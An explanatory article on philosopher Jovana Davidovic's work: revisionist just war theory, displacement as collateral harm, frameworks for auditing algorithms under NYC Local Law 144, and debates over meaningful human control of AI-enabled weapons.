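# Jovana Davidovic: from just war theory to AI auditing and military AI

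## Her career and her work on the ethics of war

Jovana Davidovic is a philosopher who works on the ethics of war and the ethics of artificial intelligence. She is an associate professor at the University of Iowa, a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), and Chief Ethics Officer of BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms. Her two subjects now overlap because armies use AI to find targets and to advise the people who strike them. She brought to the study of military AI a long record of writing on when killing in war is permissible, and practical experience of assessing algorithms for the harm they can do.

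She received her doctorate from the University of Minnesota in 2011, according to the notes to *When can I blame the Artificial Intelligence?*, a Stockdale Center podcast episode in which she was the guest. The University of Iowa's *Jovana Davidovic* page lists earlier work at the Center for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics, at the Australian National University in Canberra. The library record of her 2012 article *The International Rule of Law and Killing in War* gives her affiliation as Charles Sturt University, which places her in Australia around that year. By 2018 her papers listed her as an associate professor of philosophy at Iowa, where she also holds a secondary appointment at the Law School and the Center for Human Rights.

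In 2021–22 she was a resident fellow at the United States Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership, and she remains a senior research fellow there, according to her PRIO profile. In Oslo she co-leads, with Greg Reichberg, a Norwegian-funded project on the ethical risks of AI-enabled weapons. She also leads BABL AI's ethics and risk practice, which serves clients in finance, insurance and healthcare as well as defence, according to the firm's own account, *BABL AI Ethics Chief Featured in Iowa Magazine for Global Work* (Werner, 2026).

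### Just war theory and its revisionists

Just war theory is the branch of ethics concerned with when going to war is justified and how people may fight one. Its traditional form separates the moral rules for resorting to war (*jus ad bellum*) from those for fighting it (*jus in bello*). To fight justly, soldiers must meet three conditions. Discrimination requires them to attack only legitimate targets. Proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the military gain. Necessity permits only the least harmful of the options that satisfy proportionality. If troops can take a bridge in two ways, and in one they would lose more equipment but endanger fewer civilians, they must choose that one.

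Because the two sets of rules are separate, a soldier in an unjust war can still fight justly. Philosophers call this the independence thesis, and it leads to the moral equality of combatants, the view that soldiers on both sides do no wrong merely by fighting. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the classic modern statement of this traditional view. The international law of war has the same structure.

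Revisionists reject all this. The best known of them, Jeff McMahan, argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that the morality of killing does not change when someone declares a war. On the traditional view, a soldier becomes a legitimate target by posing a threat. McMahan's counterexample is a murderer who has already killed ten people and shoots at the police sent to stop him. The police threaten him, but they keep their right not to be shot because their threat is justified. McMahan concludes that a person becomes liable to attack by being morally responsible for a *wrongful* threat. It follows that soldiers without a just cause almost never fight justly. Their opponents are not legitimate targets, so attacks on them violate the requirement of discrimination. These attacks also violate proportionality, because they serve no good aim that could outweigh the harm to civilians.

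Davidovic mostly sides with the revisionists, whose family of views she also calls "individualist" and "reductionist". In *Should the Changing Character of War Affect Our Theories of War?* (2016), she gives one of her reasons, which is that war now barely resembles the conflicts that just war theorists and the drafters of humanitarian law had in mind a few decades ago. Drones are part of the change, but she thinks the larger problem is that wars no longer have clear limits in time and space and that new kinds of actors fight them. As a result, people disagree about whether a given conflict is a war, and so about which norms govern it. Traditionalists have to settle that question first, because they hold that different rules apply in war and in peace. Revisionists apply the ordinary principles of responsibility and liability to harm in both, so they can assess a drone strike far from any battlefield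 without first deciding whether it is part of a war.

This is a reason to take revisionism seriously, which is all Davidovic claims, but it does not prove revisionism. A traditionalist could reply that unclear borders call for a better definition of war, and that clear cases of war may still be special even if borderline cases are hard to classify.

### Should the law treat both sides alike?

If soldiers in an unjust war do wrong by fighting, it seems natural to make their fighting illegal. Davidovic has published two articles on whether the law should do this, and they lean toward opposite answers.

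The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes philosophers who ask first what the laws of war should be from those who ask first what individuals have moral reason to do. In her 2012 article *The International Rule of Law and Killing in War*, Davidovic argued that answering the second question does not settle the first. She agreed with McMahan that a soldier without a just cause has strong reasons not to fight, but denied that the law could forbid only such soldiers to fight. She relied on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's conditions for any working system of rules, which include that laws be clear and that people be able to follow them. Most soldiers believe their cause is just, so those without a just cause could not tell that the law applied to them. Fixing this would require a tribunal that could rule on the justice of a war quickly enough to tell soldiers whether they may fight.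 McMahan hopes for roughly that kind of institution, but Davidovic thought no tribunal could rule quickly enough. She concluded that the laws of war and ordinary morality will never coincide on this point.

Seven years later she argued against the consensus she had helped to defend. *Reconsidering the Legal Equality of Combatants* (2019), which her faculty page dates to 2020, observes that even philosophers who reject the *moral* equality of combatants accept their *legal* equality. Their reasons are usually pragmatic: soldiers might do even more harm if the law simply forbade them to fight. Davidovic argues that this "sweeping commitment" is a mistake, and that it often rests on a misunderstanding of how international law governs behaviour. A draft paper on her Iowa page, about fighting in war and "expressive theories of law", may indicate part of her reasoning. On such theories, a law can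 change conduct by expressing condemnation as well as by threatening penalties.

The 2012 article raises an obvious difficulty for the 2019 one. Soldiers were no better able to know whether their war was just in 2019 than in 2012, and no tribunal had been set up in the meantime. The two positions may still be compatible. One can reject a sweeping commitment to equality and still keep equality in many cases, and a law might guide governments and senior officers even where a private in the field could not apply it. But a defender of unequal laws has to say whom they would guide and how, and the 2012 article explains well why that is hard.

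The rest of her work from these years also deals with law. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' publications, lists papers on what gives the international community standing to punish crimes such as torture, on the International Criminal Court and its fund for victims, and on criminal trials after a conflict, which she defends against the charge that they undermine reconciliation. Her first article on war, from 2008, argued that humanitarian intervention is obligatory whenever it is permissible. A 2016 paper on refugees argued that states that fought in a war owe its refugees a remedy for harm done, while other states owe them aid, two duties that people tend to conflate.

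### Counting the displaced

That idea of remedy is central to *Displacement as Significant Collateral Harm in War* (2018). When soldiers and lawyers judge whether an attack is proportionate, they count the civilians it will kill or injure and the civilian property it will destroy, but not the people it will drive from their homes. Davidovic found no discussion of this harm in the central texts on proportionality, and the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* never directly addresses it. In a shorter version for *Ethics & International Affairs* (2017), she guessed that planners ignore displacement because they think it is not harmful enough to matter or because they think its harm is too hard to predict. She set out to show that both beliefs are false.

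Davidovic compares displacement to the destruction of hospitals and water plants. Everyone agrees that destroying a water plant counts against an attack, even if the building is empty. The best explanation is that people will later die from lack of clean water, in numbers that planners can estimate. Planners can also estimate how many people will die of diarrhoea, malaria and respiratory infections after fleeing to a camp without enough staff or supplies. Anyone who counts the loss of a water plant against an attack for this reason must therefore count displacement against it too.

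She then works through an example. A unit needs to cross a river and seize a large ammunition store. The plan exposes 10 civilians to a 70 percent risk of death, and it will displace 2,500 others. The commander has rightly judged that the store is worth the risk to 10 civilians but would not be worth the same risk to 20. On the usual count, then, the crossing is permissible. Now suppose that 0.5 people per 10,000 die each day in the region in normal times, and that the rate in the nearby camp is 40 times as high:

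2,500 × (0.5 ÷ 10,000) × 40 = 5 deaths a day

After two days, the camp has added 10 deaths to the 7 expected from the attack itself. The commander had already ruled out 14 deaths, the number expected with 20 civilians at risk.

A 40-fold increase is a high assumption for an ordinary camp, and much of Davidovic's evidence comes from emergencies. It includes a study by the US Centers for Disease Control of camps during the Rwandan crisis of 1994, which gives 34 to 54 deaths per 10,000 people a day in what was then Zaire, but only 4.7 for an earlier crisis in Ethiopia. Her conclusion holds even at the Ethiopian rate, because the 2,500 would still suffer about one additional death a day and the crossing would pass its limit in about a week. She also leaves out deaths on the road and in unofficial settlements, where conditions are usually worse.

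Davidovic thinks the unit's attack across the river could still be permissible, because displacement, unlike death, can be repaired while it is still going on. She calls such an attack "conditionally" proportionate, meaning that it becomes permissible if the attacking side has arranged for staffed camps, help for neighbouring countries and, where the land will stay unliveable for years, a quick route to asylum. Displacement also counts in the test of necessity, where including it can reverse the ranking of two plans. She does not want officers to make these calculations under fire. Planners could estimate displacement before the war begins, just as others already prepare the blast-radius estimates that officers use.

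Although she sympathizes with the revisionists, she built the argument on traditional premises, including the independence thesis. She says she did so because military practitioners mostly think in those terms and she wanted them to take the argument seriously.

One of the journal's referees doubted that the problem belonged to just war theory. In the exchange that the journal put online as *RESPONSE (in bold) TO 'Displacement as Significant Collateral Harm in War'*, the referee suggested that refugees suffer because the international system resettles few of them, blocks many from claiming asylum and underfunds the UN refugee agency. On this view, the non-military actors who run that system are to blame. Davidovic replied that those who cause a harm in the world as it is must answer for it. If a cure for cancer were possible, she argued, the duty to find it would not entitle anyone to pour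 carcinogens into streams in the meantime.

The reply is persuasive for the first days and weeks but weakens with time, as Davidovic accepts. She says that if an enemy government stops food from reaching a camp, the attacker's responsibility shrinks, and after long enough the attacker is no longer solely responsible for the deaths. She puts the cut-off at "probably significantly higher than a month" but doesn't give an exact figure. Since her formula multiplies deaths by days, the choice of cut-off can decide whether an attack is permissible, and a planner would need a specific number to use the formula.

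### The first audit

Davidovic thanks Shea Brown and Ali Hasan, among others, at the end of the displacement paper. By then the three had begun working together on a different problem. Brown (2021) recalls in *Algorithm Auditing Framework*, a short February post on BABL AI's site, that about three years earlier they faced the prospect of carrying out an "algorithm audit", a structured assessment of an algorithm and its use. They found plenty of principles and proposals, but no framework they could put into practice without improvising. They wrote their own, tested it quietly, and published it in 2021 in the journal *Big Data & Society*. Brown's post is a participant's account on the firm's own site, and it does not name the client or the algorithm.

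If his dating is right, the first audit came in early 2018, before the displacement paper and the article on legal equality appeared. Davidovic continued to work on the ethics of war alongside auditing. In 2021, the year of the audit framework, she also published on when military leaders may speak out in politics, and in 2022 she published a second paper on assessing algorithms and one on the ethics of enhancing soldiers. Her work on military AI developed over the same period. A version of her Iowa page from about 2021 lists drafts on machine learning in military decisions and on responsibility for those decisions. Zaluska (2025), in a news story for the university, describes the Oslo project as building on five years of research on AI-enabled weapons, which would put the start of that research around 2020. Her articles on human control of such weapons, including *Rethinking human roles in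 AI warfare* (2025), came later.

Zaluska reports that Davidovic's long-standing questions about discrimination and proportionality "got complicated" when AI tools became part of the decisions. The commander at the river, for example, has to know how many civilians are near the ammunition store and which of the people there are fighters. If a machine-learning system supplies the answers, her judgement of proportionality can be only as good as the system's estimates, and someone has to find out beforehand how often those estimates are wrong and for which people.

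## Two frameworks for auditing algorithms

BABL AI, the Iowa City firm where Davidovic is Chief Ethics Officer, sells services that include finding out how often an algorithm is wrong, and about whom. It also advises companies on the risks of their AI and runs a certificate course for auditors. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe their work there as consulting, auditing and research. That paper contains the second of two auditing frameworks that Davidovic helped to write. The first dates from 2021, and the word "audit" means quite different things in the two.

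### The 2021 framework

In *The algorithm audit* (2021), Brown, Davidovic and Hasan argued that earlier proposals for ethical audits were either too abstract to carry out or limited to technical measures of fairness and transparency. They called their alternative a "sketch" that needed more work before anyone could implement it, although according to Brown they had already tested it.

They define an audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on people's rights and interests, and of the features or situations that cause it. They leave out benefits because regulators mainly want to find and limit harm.

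The auditor first establishes the purpose of the audit. A regulator may want to know whether a bank's lending algorithm meets a legal standard. A vendor or buyer may want to control its ethical and reputational risks. Voters, investors or customers may want a general ethical assessment before they decide whether to deal with a company.

The auditor next considers the context, which Brown and colleagues think most other proposals neglect. The auditor asks who uses the algorithm, what they believe it is for, what they do with its output and whether a person can intervene. A loan-risk tool, for example, may do harm because its training data are skewed, but how a loan officer uses the score may matter more. Two technically identical algorithms can therefore get very different audit results.

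Once the context is clear, the auditor lists everyone the algorithm could affect and every interest of theirs it might plausibly threaten. Brown and colleagues give the example of fictitious software that grades student essays. Its stakeholders include students, parents, teachers, the school, the vendor, regulators and society at large. The software may treat some groups of students worse than others, so the auditor has to list those groups separately.

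The auditor then scores the algorithm on thirteen "metrics", meaning its ethically important features, in five categories: bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access. A score can be a written assessment, a number from 1 to 5 or a simple label such as "good" or "bad". As far as possible, the auditor scores each metric without considering anyone's interests. For example, the auditor can test whether the software gives lower marks to poorer students before deciding whom that harms and how.

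The relevancy matrix connects the metrics to the interests. For each pair, the auditor asks how much a poor score on the metric could threaten the interest. The answer should depend on the context and not on the algorithm's actual score, so that separate teams can score the metrics and fill in the matrix, and reuse the results.

In the essay-grading example, Brown and colleagues fill in the matrix for two of the students' interests, privacy and non-discrimination. Societal bias has high relevance to non-discrimination but low relevance to privacy, because a grader can favour richer students without exposing anyone's data. Transparency about how the vendor collects and uses data has high relevance to privacy. It has medium relevance to non-discrimination, because the vendor might use student essays to update the software and so compound an existing bias.

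The published example includes the matrix but no metric scores. The scores in the table below are invented, on the assumption that the software marks poorer students down and the vendor does not tell students what happens to their essays. The software therefore scores low on both metrics, where a low score is bad.

| Student's interest | Metric | Metric score (invented) | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
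| Privacy | Societal bias | Low | Low | Not flagged |
| Privacy | Transparency of data use and collection | Low | High | Flagged |
| Fair treatment | Societal bias | Low | High | Flagged |
| Fair treatment | Transparency of data use and collection | Low | Medium | Depends on the purpose |

A pair is a warning sign when the score is low and the relevance is high. How the results are used depends on the purpose of the audit. A privacy regulator would look only at the second row. A vendor managing its risks would have to explain both flagged rows and could use the auditor's written comments to fix them. A parent seeking a general ethical assessment might also object to the fourth row. If the vendor told students plainly what it did with their essays, the transparency score would rise and only the bias row would remain flagged.

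The matrix's main strength is that it makes an auditor's reasoning visible, but it does not make that reasoning less subjective. An auditor who rated the fourth row "high" instead of "medium" would produce a third flag. Brown and colleagues want a written justification for every cell and standard rubrics for every score, and they say much of the work on scoring is still to be done. They also admit that two metrics, the potential for abuse and the infringement of legal rights, do not fit neatly, because scoring them requires considering people's interests. There is also no rule for weighing one stakeholder against another. The vendor is a stakeholder too, and its interest in secrecy may conflict with the students' interest in knowing what it does with their data.

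### The criterion audit

Brown and colleagues had set aside the questions of who should perform audits and how regulators should organise them. By 2024 those questions were pressing, because lawmakers had begun to require audits with little guidance on how to do them. Khoa Lam and five co-authors from BABL AI, including Davidovic, proposed the "criterion audit".

A criterion audit is an independent external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor works from a list of criteria derived from those requirements, and the system complies only if it satisfies all of them. Each criterion must be specific enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence.

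Lam and colleagues model their framework on financial auditing, in which an outside accountant checks a company's accounts against public standards so that investors can rely on them. They therefore want public criteria, standard training and accreditation for auditors, and at least part of the results open to everyone.

Auditors can carry out such an audit in two ways. In direct assessment, they test the system themselves or interview the people it affects. In indirect verification, the company does the testing and the auditors judge whether it did the work properly. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on indirect verification, partly because it is cheaper for companies that already have internal audit teams.

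The procedure has five steps. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. First, in *scoping*, the auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the software works and whether the company has tested it for bias. Second, the company *submits documents* to show that it meets each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Third, in *verification*, the auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by reading official communication logs or watching staff rerun a calculation. Fourth, the auditor *publishes a report* that gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may see the report beforehand, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions. The last step is *certification* that the software has passed or failed.

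### New York's law on hiring tools

Lam and colleagues show how this works with New York City's Local Law 144. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public.

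The law's central measure is the impact ratio. To calculate it, an auditor divides the selection rate of one group by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 30 percent of the women who apply and 50 percent of the men, the impact ratio for women is:

30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of an adverse effect on the group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

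BABL AI's criteria for the law fall into three categories. The largest covers disparate impact, a difference in outcomes between groups, whether or not anyone intended it. The company must justify its choice of data, define a positive outcome, report the impact ratios and their uncertainty, and calculate whether any difference in selection rates is statistically significant. Significance matters because a ratio of 0.6 can arise by chance. If the tool selected 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance would be about 1 in 250 under the test that Lam and colleagues prescribe for large samples. If it selected 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the difference would not be statistically significant under the test for small samples.

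The other two groups of criteria go beyond the text of the law. The governance criteria require the company to have a person or committee accountable for bias, with enough influence to change the product. The risk assessment criteria require it to have looked for sources of bias throughout the tool's design and use. Lam and colleagues defend these additions by arguing that nobody can trust the numbers without knowing how the company chose them. In their example, a tool shows recruiters candidates in pages, and people on the first page are much more likely to get a call. An auditor who learns this from the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, because a ratio calculated without page position might not show the real disadvantage.

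A tool with a ratio of 0.6 can still pass. The relevant criterion requires the company to justify the group's disadvantage, and the auditor decides whether the justification is good enough. The law is even weaker, since it sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require a tool to pass its audit.

### What changed between the two frameworks

The 2021 framework hardly counts as an audit by the standards of the 2024 paper. Lam and colleagues reserve the word for evaluations with a definite outcome and distinguish them from risk and impact assessments, which are open-ended. In their introduction, they class the 2021 article among "qualitative assessments of risks or impacts".

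In the 2021 framework, the auditor assesses whom an algorithm could hurt. The 2024 framework keeps this assessment in its risk criteria but assigns it to the company, and the auditor checks that the company did it rigorously and from the perspective of several affected groups.

The change makes audits easier to repeat and compare, which matters to organisations that run dozens or hundreds of algorithms. It also limits the auditor to what the law covers. If a law on essay grading dealt only with bias by race and sex, the imaginary grader could pass a criterion audit even if its vendor told students nothing about their data. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the "misdirected focus" of Local Law 144 limits what their own criteria can achieve, because the law specifies in detail which ratios to disclose but does not require anyone to address the bias they reveal.

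### Paying for one's own audit

Companies choose and pay their auditors, and under indirect verification they also supply the evidence. This gives auditors a commercial reason to be lenient. Lam and colleagues write that little or nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and that companies can practise "opinion shopping", looking for the auditor most likely to approve. An auditing firm that follows strict independence rules risks losing business to one that observes only the legal minimum.

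Lam and colleagues point out that financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit. They consider an auditor independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Possible safeguards include legal liability for false assurance, limits on selling other services to audit clients and government selection of auditors. But the comparison with finance supports these safeguards more than it supports current practice in AI auditing. AI auditing has very little experience with independence rules, while financial auditing has, as they note, two centuries of it.

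Their more surprising reply, on evidence, is that indirect verification may make auditors *more* independent, because auditors who run the tests themselves would then have to judge their own work. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. Their argument has some force if the question is whether the testing was rigorous. But job applicants care whether the tool is biased, and an auditor who can choose the data is clearly better placed to find out. One who only reruns the company's calculation will catch a false number but may miss data the company never submitted.

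The paper's ethics statement discloses that all six authors work for BABL AI, a for-profit business that has performed these audits since 2022 and would benefit if they became widespread. This is more candid than the 2021 article, in which Brown, Davidovic and Hasan declared no potential conflicts of interest although they listed BABL AI Research as an affiliation.

The best outside evidence comes from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities. The team collected every Local Law 144 audit it could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. BABL AI produced 16 percent of the reports, making it the third most common auditor.

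Gerchick and colleagues criticise one auditor for declaring that tools had "passed" when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by this auditor with a "failed" result. They don't name the auditor in the text, but they cite two BABL AI audits, from 2023 and 2024, of a matching tool made by Eightfold. They also raise doubts about artificial test data. One of their examples is a BABL AI audit in which such data produced equal selection rates for every group.

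The lack of failures is what one would expect if opinion shopping were common, but it does not prove that BABL AI is lenient. Companies with bad tools may never commission an audit, or may fix their tools before it ends. These explanations cannot be distinguished using the published record.

The missing data are a more serious problem. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a comfortable ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could in principle lie below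 0.8. They accept that such an extreme case is unlikely, and the figure drops to 28 percent if the missing applicants resemble the rest.

Some of their recommendations nevertheless favour the criterion audit. They want auditors to reach a clear determination under published guidelines and reports to describe the company's internal governance, and they cite Lam and colleagues on both points. They object to a verdict of "passed" when no common rules define what it means, a danger Lam and colleagues had also described.

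### How the city has enforced the law

Lam and colleagues argue that audits work only within a wider system that includes standard-setters, certifying bodies and an agency that enforces the law. In New York that agency is the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action the department had taken under Local Law 144.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an early search of 267 employers that found only 14 published audit reports. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether its software counts as a covered tool. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer owed one, a situation that Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) named in the title of their paper, *Null Compliance*. According to Consumer Reports, the researchers also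 thought that company lawyers might see breaking the law as less risky than publishing evidence of bias that could attract lawsuits. If so, the published audits are disproportionately favourable.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, released an audit of the department's work. According to his newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble spotting violations, particularly when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and found problems in how the department handled complaints. According to a guide for employers, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while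 the department had found one.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes other signs that the department is becoming more active: a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now.

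Stricter enforcement would lead to more published audits and make it harder for employers to hide unfavourable results by publishing nothing. But it would not oblige any employer to change or drop a tool with a ratio of 0.6, because Local Law 144 requires no action on an audit's findings. A different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, is responsible for acting against unfair treatment itself.

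## Her argument about human control of weapons

Davidovic says that most proposals for managing the risks of AI-enabled weapons rely heavily on human control or human judgement. In the strictest version, a person must approve each lethal decision, which soldiers and engineers call having a "human in the loop". If the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, the human is "on the loop". Diplomats and campaigners make a broader demand for "meaningful human control", meaning that people should keep real and not just nominal control over AI systems, especially weapons.

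Nobody has settled what "meaningful human control" requires. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, traces the phrase's entry into diplomacy to a 2014 briefing paper by the campaign group Article 36, and compares four definitions. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control says the commander must know the target area, have time to deliberate, and be able to react to any change since planning the attack and to call it off. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, asks only that trained people make informed decisions about a properly tested weapon.

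The demand is still popular. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons designed to target people.

Davidovic challenged the consensus in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, published in June 2022 on War on the Rocks, a national security website. She shares her opponents' aims of making weapons safe, sparing civilians and knowing whom to hold responsible. But she worries that armies will get "pretend human control" and neglect safeguards that would work better.

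Davidovic thinks people can control a weapon without making a separate decision for every shot. Her example is Aegis, a ship-defence system from the 1970s that can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. Its commander's judgement shapes what it does through "doctrines" chosen in advance, which can let Aegis fire by itself at one kind of threat and require a person's approval for another.

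### Three arguments against relying on it

Supporters of human control often admire Collaborative Operations in Denied Environments (CODE), a project to let one person supervise a group of drones. On a search-and-destroy mission, the operator draws a box on the map, confirms the targets the drones propose and accepts the plan of attack, which gives the operator three chances to prevent a mistake.

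Davidovic's first argument is that some systems work better without a human in the loop. A ship's crew may not have time to approve each shot during a missile attack. In a large CODE operation, hundreds of drones could share information and change their behaviour in response, and the operator might not understand why. Davidovic argues that if a weapon makes fewer mistakes without a human, nobody can defend keeping one on grounds of safety, the reason most people give. This is hard to dispute, but it applies only if the weapon does make fewer mistakes, and she cites no trial in which CODE or any other system did better alone.

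Her second argument is that a human can have enough time and information and still exercise no real control. Armies test these weapons together with their operators. When the two perform badly together, developers often change the display or the training until operators accept the machine's correct outputs. Davidovic imagines a system that tells officers how likely an object is to be a legitimate target. The test staff distrust it whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. Once the developers remove the misleading information, the staff rightly rely on the system. She asks how much control operators still have when developers have adjusted the display to win their agreement.

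One could object that good instruments always guide their users, and that a pilot with clearer dials is still flying the plane. The answer depends on whether operators can still catch the machine's errors. In an invented example, a system recommends 1,000 targets, of which 950 are legitimate.

| | Legitimate targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, before tuning | 100 | 20 | 120 |
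| Operator, after tuning | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| No operator | 0 | 50 | 50 |

After the tuning, attacks on wrong targets have more than doubled, and the operator now stops only 5 of the 50. The developers would probably still call the tuning a success because it has more than halved the errors overall. But one day the object beside the target will be a real school bus. Davidovic's example gives testers a good reason to count wrong approvals separately from wrong refusals, though it does not prove that tuning always increases wrong approvals.

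Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) raises the related concern that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, is one of the ways decision-support software can weaken the judgement that the law of war requires.

Davidovic's third argument is about weapons that find their own targets. HARPY, an Israeli weapon, circles over an area its operators chose before launch and destroys any radar it detects there. Davidovic imagines a similar weapon that attacks enemy combatants, a weapon that most supporters of human control would forbid.

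She then compares two decisions. In one, an operator targets a man who is in enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. In the other, the operator sets an automatic defence system to engage anyone who meets the same conditions. If the data are equally good, Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between choosing one target and defining a class of targets, and she holds that any difference depends on which method works better.

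She allows that armies should perhaps not use AI at all in some weapons, such as killer robots that use facial recognition.

### Five purposes of control

The 2022 article left open what a human is supposed to add. In January 2023, Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argued that people who call for control rarely say what they want it for, and that the answer determines where the human should be. She identified five purposes:

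- **Safety and precision.** The human prevents mistakes, such as an attack on someone whose rolled-up carpet the software has taken for a rocket launcher.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** Someone must answer for the harm. Software that reveals the reasons for a decision may be enough for accountability, but responsibility needs a person, because nobody can meaningfully hold a machine responsible.
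- **Morality and dignity.** Some people think that only a moral being may decide to kill, or that death by machine violates the victim's dignity.
- **Democratic engagement and consent.** People should be able to understand and challenge decisions about them, such as a prisoner's risk score at a parole hearing.
- **Institutional stability.** The appearance of control may help people trust an institution, even if it makes no measurable difference to safety. Davidovic doesn't say whether this is a good reason.

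The first three can diverge widely on a ship with Aegis. Suppose a dozen missiles and one unidentified crewed aircraft are approaching the ship.

If the purpose is safety, the human should have whatever role tests show results in the fewest mistakes. For the missiles, the commander would probably choose the doctrine beforehand and then let Aegis fire. The aircraft may leave more time, and a person might notice something the system has missed, so the commander might have to confirm the shot.

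The navy has more freedom in assigning responsibility. It could make the commander who activates the doctrine answerable for the result, or divide responsibility among the commander, the developers and the officials who bought the system. Davidovic thinks even an arbitrary assignment could work if it is clear. But the responsible person needs to understand enough about Aegis to be justified in believing it will work, because on some accounts ignorance would otherwise excuse them.

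On most accounts, Davidovic writes, dignity requires a human to be the final link in the chain of decisions that leads to a death. This requirement applies to the aircraft but not to the missiles, which have nobody inside. Someone would therefore have to decide to shoot at this particular crew, even if tests showed that Aegis made fewer mistakes alone.

Safety and dignity could therefore require opposite arrangements for the same aircraft. Davidovic's framework exposes this conflict, which a general call for "meaningful human control" would hide. But it doesn't determine which purpose should prevail. She asks only that policymakers state their main purposes and design institutions to serve them.

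### The 2025 Comment

Davidovic's next publication on the subject, *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, is a three-page Comment that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 13 October 2025. In it, she argues that policies to reduce the risks of military AI need a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control. According to PRIO's summary (2025), the taxonomy distinguishes the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. "Targets" here means the things a policy governs.

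The 2023 paper had already covered purposes. In a later paper that draws on the Comment, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Davidovic gives examples of the types of human involvement, including control, judgement, deliberation and the preservation of a human's intentions or values. One type can be present without another. An Aegis doctrine, for example, may carry out the commander's intention perfectly although nobody deliberates about a particular shot. If a policy required "human involvement" without naming a type, a navy would not know whether carrying out the commander's intention was enough.

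Specifying what a rule covers matters for a similar reason. A rule about weapons that fire by themselves may not cover software that only recommends whom to attack. DiNapoli finds this gap in the Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons, which excludes systems that are not themselves weapons and so doesn't govern separate software that nominates targets.

In two footnotes to *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) name Davidovic's Comment among writing that uses "AI" imprecisely. They object to phrases such as "AI tools" and "AI weapons", and argue that debates about military AI lump together systems with little in common. For example, a language model that answers office email and a vision system that identifies tanks have different faults and need different rules.

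The criticism of the wording is fair, but Wood and colleagues don't show that it undermines her conclusions, and they make a similar demand to hers that policies specify their targets. The criticism may apply better to her 2022 article. Aegis dates from the 1970s and HARPY looks for radar signals, so experience with either is weak evidence about a machine-learning system that has to distinguish fighters from civilians.

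### When civilians arrive later

Davidovic's claim that choosing one target is morally like defining a class of them depends on having "equally good data" in both cases. Data that is good when an operator defines the class can stop being good within an hour.

Suppose an operator sends a weapon to wait for enemy trucks on an empty road. Suppose also that in each hour there is a 5 percent chance that civilians will settle beside the place where it will strike, and that once there they stay. These figures are invented too. If the weapon strikes after six hours, the probability that civilians are there is:

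1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

The operator who defined the class six hours earlier is taking a one-in-four risk of hitting people who were not on the road then. An operator who looked at the road immediately before firing could see them.

The weapon's own sensors might help with discrimination by checking that each vehicle still fits the description of an enemy truck. But that description doesn't cover the people nearby, and proportionality depends on them and on how much destroying the truck still matters. Davidovic mentions worries about HARPY's inability to assess collateral harm, and she suggests enemy ships as targets for her imagined weapon because they keep the risk of such harm low. Choosing ships simplifies her example but leaves out the hardest cases.

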